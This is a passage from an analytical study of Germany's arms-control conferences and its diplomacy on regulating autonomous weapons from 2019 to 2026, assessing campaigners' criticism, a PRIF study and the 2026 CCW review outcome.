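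The forum is the best evidence against the harsher reading of Pletsch's report, that Germany wanted only to slow the talks down. A government with that aim would hardly have given Docherty an international audience for a draft treaty structure. But hosting a debate did not commit Germany to anything, and Maas could use the campaigners' moral language there without having to respond to their demand.

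### The conference of November 2020

That demand had not changed by the autumn. In August Human Rights Watch published *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of the 97 countries that had publicly explained their views since 2013. Many of the entries describe a gap much like the one Pletsch saw in Germany. According to the survey, Canada's prime minister had told his foreign minister to advance efforts towards a ban, but Canadian officials had not supported negotiations on a treaty. Bulgaria, Croatia and Denmark also insisted on a human role in decisions to use force without backing a ban treaty. Germany was unusual mainly because its ministers had promised so much.

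At the GGE meeting in September 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) recalled the declaration that France, Germany and others had endorsed a year earlier. It said that political declarations "certainly have merit" but were insufficient for killer robots, and that it was time to prepare negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2021) later found widespread support for such an instrument among the states at the meeting, and growing agreement on its structure.

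Six weeks after the campaign's statement, Maas addressed the second "Capturing Technology" conference from home, where he was in quarantine. The event brought together 1,000 experts in person and online. Most of his speech was about great-power rivalry, the New START treaty on US and Russian nuclear arms, Iran and North Korea. He mentioned autonomous weapons by name twice, saying that they had "created the fear of 'killer robots'" and that Germany had contributed to a first set of guiding principles "to ensure human accountability" for their use.

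Accountability is a weaker demand than control, because an army can hold a commander accountable for an attack even if he had no real influence over the choice of target. Article 36 had already raised this problem about the principles. In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, Maas (2020) made a new proposal with the Czech Republic, Sweden, the Netherlands and Finland for a strategic process within the EU on "the responsible military use of new technologies". He did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, either as a treaty or as a distant goal, although in March 2019 he had described human control as a step towards global prohibition.

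Maas's speech, which was about arms control in general, shows that he no longer used this conference to promote the government's aim. One speech does not prove that the government had given up that aim, which the Foreign Office had restated in April. No NGO reaction to the 2020 conference has come to light, although campaigners might have been expected to object. Reaching Critical Will's *Capturing technology and rethinking arms control* (2020) is a calendar entry that gives only the date, place and theme.

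## Researchers' assessments and the question of lasting influence

### Reports by participants

The researchers who attended the conferences valued them for reasons largely unrelated to a ban treaty. Regina Surber and Daniel Stauffacher, who represented ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with information technology and peace, in March 2019, followed the discussions on biotechnology and praised the "excellent" conference reader. In *We are facing an increasing danger of a potential arms race*, Liechtenstein (2019) asked Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations why Germany had organised the event. Franke thought Germany wanted to signal that arms control mattered at a time when the United States was leaving agreements and many countries were building up their forces. She said that before states could agree on autonomous weapons, they had to decide whether to limit the spread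 of certain systems, set common rules for their use or prohibit them.

In 2020 the Foreign Office worked with six research institutes. One of them, SIPRI, ran a session on military AI for more than 200 participants. The speakers included the chair of the GGE and experts from the Red Cross, NATO, Airbus and ICRAC. ICRAC had signed the 2019 letter to Maas, so the programme included at least one critic of German policy. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Graef of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH led a session on how new technology could help arms control. According to IFSH's *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office*, they discussed using commercial satellite images to check whether states were complying with agreements, and open-source software to build trust between them.

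Specialists evidently found the meetings useful, but their reports are weak evidence of any wider effect. SIPRI and IFSH described sessions they had organised themselves, and neither examined whether any government acted differently afterwards. An institute that hopes to be a partner again also has little reason to report that a conference was not useful.

### The PRIF study

The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) examined what came of the series in a study commissioned by Greenpeace. Baldus, Daase and colleagues (2023) reviewed ten years of German arms control policy in seven fields, from nuclear weapons to new technologies. They asked which initiatives Germany had started and which had gained political momentum.

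The researchers relied mainly on the German government's annual disarmament report. They compared it with their own research and other scholars' work, and in some cases with German statements and proposals from the negotiations. They then described Germany's part in each field using six roles, three supporting arms control and three opposing it.

| Role | What the state does | German example in the study |
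|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Starts work on rules for a new area, or on strengthening existing ones | The formal talks on autonomous weapons |
| Supporter | Backs other states' proposals early and actively | The chemical weapons watchdog, OPCW |
| Follower | Attends talks and joins agreements, but contributes little at first | None |
| Silent state | Stays out of talks and joins agreements late or never | None |
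| Hesitator | Withholds support at first and responds with criticism and counterproposals | Artificial intelligence |
| Opponent | Openly rejects proposals, works against them or stays away from negotiations | The treaty banning nuclear weapons, where Germany was an opponent or hesitator |

Baldus and colleagues assessed "Capturing Technology" together with Frank-Walter Steinmeier's earlier attempt, in 2016, to restart conventional arms control in Europe. They concluded that neither had revived arms control internationally, but that the initiatives had made German engagement steadier, mainly among the officials and experts who work on these subjects day to day.

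Reviving arms control was a lot to expect of a conference series. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, the United States and Russia then both left the Open Skies Treaty, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2023, the organisers cancelled another planned "Rethinking Arms Control" conference because of the conflicts at the time. Baldus and colleagues asked whether German initiatives could be more than symbolic when decisive powers were not taking part. They also saw a case for continuing, since the initiatives might help rebuild cooperation after the war in Ukraine.

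The claim about steadier engagement is less well supported. It is a single sentence about both Steinmeier's initiative and Maas's, with no comparison of German activity before and after the conferences. Its main support is a short list of follow-up projects.

The study's background also matters. Greenpeace had signed the letter to Maas in 2019 and wanted a more active German policy. PRIF had close ties to the ministry, and Baldus and colleagues list their own institute among the think tanks whose expertise Germany uses. Two of them, Jana Baldus and Anna-Katharina Ferl, had belonged to a doctoral programme that the Foreign Office funded and that included placements of at least three months in the ministry. According to PRIF's *Engage in Dialogue*, one of the doctoral researchers, apparently Ferl, helped plan panels and workshops for a conference in the series. Ferl also wrote the study's conclusions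 with two others.

Because the authors knew and worked with the ministry, their verdict that the series had little international effect is more credible. Their praise for its working-level results deserves more caution, although people with inside experience are also the most likely to notice such results.

### What the follow-up projects owed to the conferences

Baldus and colleagues name three projects that came out of the series. The 2019 conference led to the Missile Dialogue Initiative and to German efforts to set up a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2020 conference led to an EU process on the responsible military use of new technologies.

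Maas had announced all three in his conference speeches. The ministry therefore had the ideas before the participants discussed them, and could have announced them elsewhere. The conference probably contributed most to the missile dialogue, because Maas wanted the experts gathered in Berlin to form its core. The study relies on the government's own disarmament report for the EU process. That report is good evidence that the process began, but not that it changed anything.

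None of the three was an attempt to ban autonomous weapons, the subject that mattered most to the campaigners. Germany continued to work on autonomous weapons in the GGE, as it had for years.

### Why Germany still rated well on autonomous weapons

Ferl and Thomas Reinhold, who wrote the study's chapter on AI and autonomous weapons, nevertheless classed Germany as a strong supporter of regulation and at times an initiator. They credited it with chairing the 2015 and 2016 informal talks, which produced the first substantial report and then the mandate for the GGE. They also cited the political declaration it proposed with France in 2017 and another Franco-German approach in 2021, which many states supported. Outside the GGE, Germany joined 70 states in a statement at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and put forward a resolution with ten others in 2023.

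Much of this activity came before the first Berlin conference. Ferl and Reinhold found that Germany took the initiative less often in later years, which they blamed mainly on the deadlock in Geneva. The pandemic had slowed the talks from 2020, and Russia blocked progress after invading Ukraine. Their chapter does not mention the conferences, even though it is favourable to German policy on autonomous weapons and one of the two researchers apparently helped to organise one of the conferences.

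The rating and the campaigners' criticism conflict less than they seem to, because Ferl and Reinhold assessed how active Germany had been, while the campaigners objected to what it proposed. Under the study's definitions, a state is a hesitator if it withholds support from an effective measure and offers a counterproposal. Someone who regards a ban treaty as the effective measure could see the 2017 declaration as such a counterproposal. Ferl and Reinhold saw it as a middle way, and so as an initiative in its own right.

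The nuclear case shows how much this choice matters. Germany voted against opening negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons and then did not take part in them, and the researchers rated it accordingly. Negotiations on a treaty against autonomous weapons had not begun, so Germany had not faced the same decisions.

The authors came closer to the campaigners' view in their general conclusions. They wrote that Germany puts its security and economic interests ahead of arms control, and that economic interests had repeatedly limited initiatives to voluntary commitments. Ferl and Reinhold also criticised Germany for having no national strategy on autonomous weapons, unlike France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

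### Changes in German policy after 2020

German policy moved closer to the campaigners' position. In 2019 Germany was offering only a declaration, but by 2021 it and France wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons, which they defined narrowly. Maas was still foreign minister and had by then hosted two conferences on the subject, so the conferences may have had some influence. But the two governments made the proposal as part of the GGE process, in which they had worked together since 2017. They also had other reasons to change their position, including pressure from NGOs and from the growing number of states that wanted binding rules.

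A simpler explanation for Germany's support of the 2023 resolution is that the foreign minister by then was Annalena Baerbock of the Greens, a party that in opposition had wanted a treaty outside the CCW if necessary. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. This took the issue to a body that can act by majority vote, as campaigners had long wanted. The resolution did not start negotiations, but it asked the UN Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others and to write a report.

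### The conference of June 2024

The Foreign Office resumed the series on 28 June 2024 with a one-day conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction. It drew 190 experts, compared with about 450 in 2019 and 1,000 at the online conference of 2020. Fernando Arias, head of the OPCW, and Günter Sautter, the government's disarmament commissioner, gave opening speeches.

The German Federal Foreign Office said it chose the new subject because it was already dealing with autonomous weapons "in depth", whereas the debate on AI and weapons of mass destruction was at an early stage. AI could make it easier to develop biological or chemical weapons, and its use in the command and control of nuclear weapons could increase the risk of escalation. The choice was reasonable for a conference meant to identify new problems, but it meant that the series no longer centred on autonomous weapons, on which campaigners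 had wanted Maas to seek a treaty.

Anja Dahlmann, head of IFSH's Berlin office, moderated the discussion on nuclear weapons and summed up the debate in the final panel. She said AI could help verify disarmament but could also speed up warfare and leave people less able to intervene when something went wrong. According to IFSH, she described political declarations on the responsible use of AI as a start that needed further work. Campaigners had said much the same about declarations on autonomous weapons, though they wanted a treaty as the next step.

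German peace groups were by then looking to other meetings. *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, a November 2024 policy paper by Çetin and Menninger, listed conferences and forums in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria that had tried to speed up the regulation of autonomous weapons. The Berlin conference is not on the list, but its subject is enough to explain the omission, which should not be read as a protest.

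### A different complaint in 2024

Elvin Çetin works for the DFG-VK and Jennifer Menninger belongs to the German section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Both organisations had signed the 2019 letter, whose signatories attacked Germany for seeking only a declaration. Çetin and Menninger acknowledged that Germany had since spoken publicly in favour of legally binding rules, but accused it of a "defensive" approach that put too little pressure on other states.

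They based this partly on a paper that Germany had sent to the UN in May 2024. In it, Germany backed a two-tier approach, also supported by the Secretary-General, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot be used lawfully, and regulate the rest. But Germany called the CCW the most suitable forum. Çetin and Menninger objected that the consensus rule lets heavily armed states block progress there and that many poorer countries cannot afford to take part. They wanted Germany to lead a push for a binding instrument in the General Assembly, where a majority could open negotiations, as it had for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

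Çetin and Menninger also compared Germany's conduct with the feminist foreign policy that Baerbock's ministry had adopted in 2023, which promised more attention to the Global South. The Foreign Office had not officially attended the forums in the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago or Sierra Leone. It attended Austria's conference in April 2024 but had not endorsed the final statement by the time they wrote. These charges are specific and easier to check than the earlier claim that German diplomats were "braking" in Geneva. They show that Germany was less active than Austria, but not that it opposed a treaty. Çetin and Menninger themselves found France and Spain, which also claimed to pursue a feminist foreign policy, more reserved than Germany.

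In their wider criticism, the peace groups described Germany as preferring to provide money and mediate rather than set the agenda, partly to protect its economic interests. Baldus and colleagues had reached nearly the same conclusion a year earlier, and had also called for a national policy on these weapons. The paper is best read as the peace groups adopting this earlier judgement and adding newer examples.

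One of those examples was the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024 after negotiations led by Germany and Namibia. The first draft called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons as a matter of urgency. In the final text, states agreed only to continue discussing an instrument, without deciding what kind it would be. Çetin and Menninger called this alarming. They did not claim that Germany had weakened the text, and a country leading such negotiations has to find wording that opponents will accept. Still, this was the kind of compromise that campaigners had feared from German bridge-building since 2019.

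### The review conference of November 2026

The same compromise came up again two years later. The Secretary-General had urged states to adopt a binding treaty by 2026, and the CCW's review conference that November was an obvious opportunity to start negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

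After a week of talks, the 128 member states reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The GGE is to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result significant. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse".

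Germany was not among the states leading the call for a binding protocol. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that Germany backed an "international instrument", while France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Politico's list of states resisting binding rules included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, but not Germany. Germany therefore again held a middle position. It may still have hoped that the instrument would become a treaty, but it asked for less at the conference than Çetin and Menninger had understood it to support in 2024.

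The final decision was close to what Germany wanted. This could be a success for German mediation, since Russia and the United States accepted a text that leaves a treaty possible. But it does not prove German influence, because similar wording was already in the Pact for the Future and was one of the few options left under the consensus rule. States that favoured a treaty, including Austria and Brazil, softened their demands in the final hours because they feared the talks would end without a decision.

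Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. JURIST describes the 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so the figure could include governments willing to accept a weaker outcome.

The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign also criticised the mandate as diluted, JURIST reports. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). These criticisms concern the conference as a whole rather than Germany.

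It would be hard to trace any of this back to the Berlin conferences. The decision in Geneva came more than seven years and two changes of government after the first conference, and the veto of a few military powers was still the main obstacle in 2026, as it had been in 2019. The conferences gave Germany no means of changing that. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the existing UN framework. Human Rights Watch had urged Germany to take that course the day before Maas opened the first conference.
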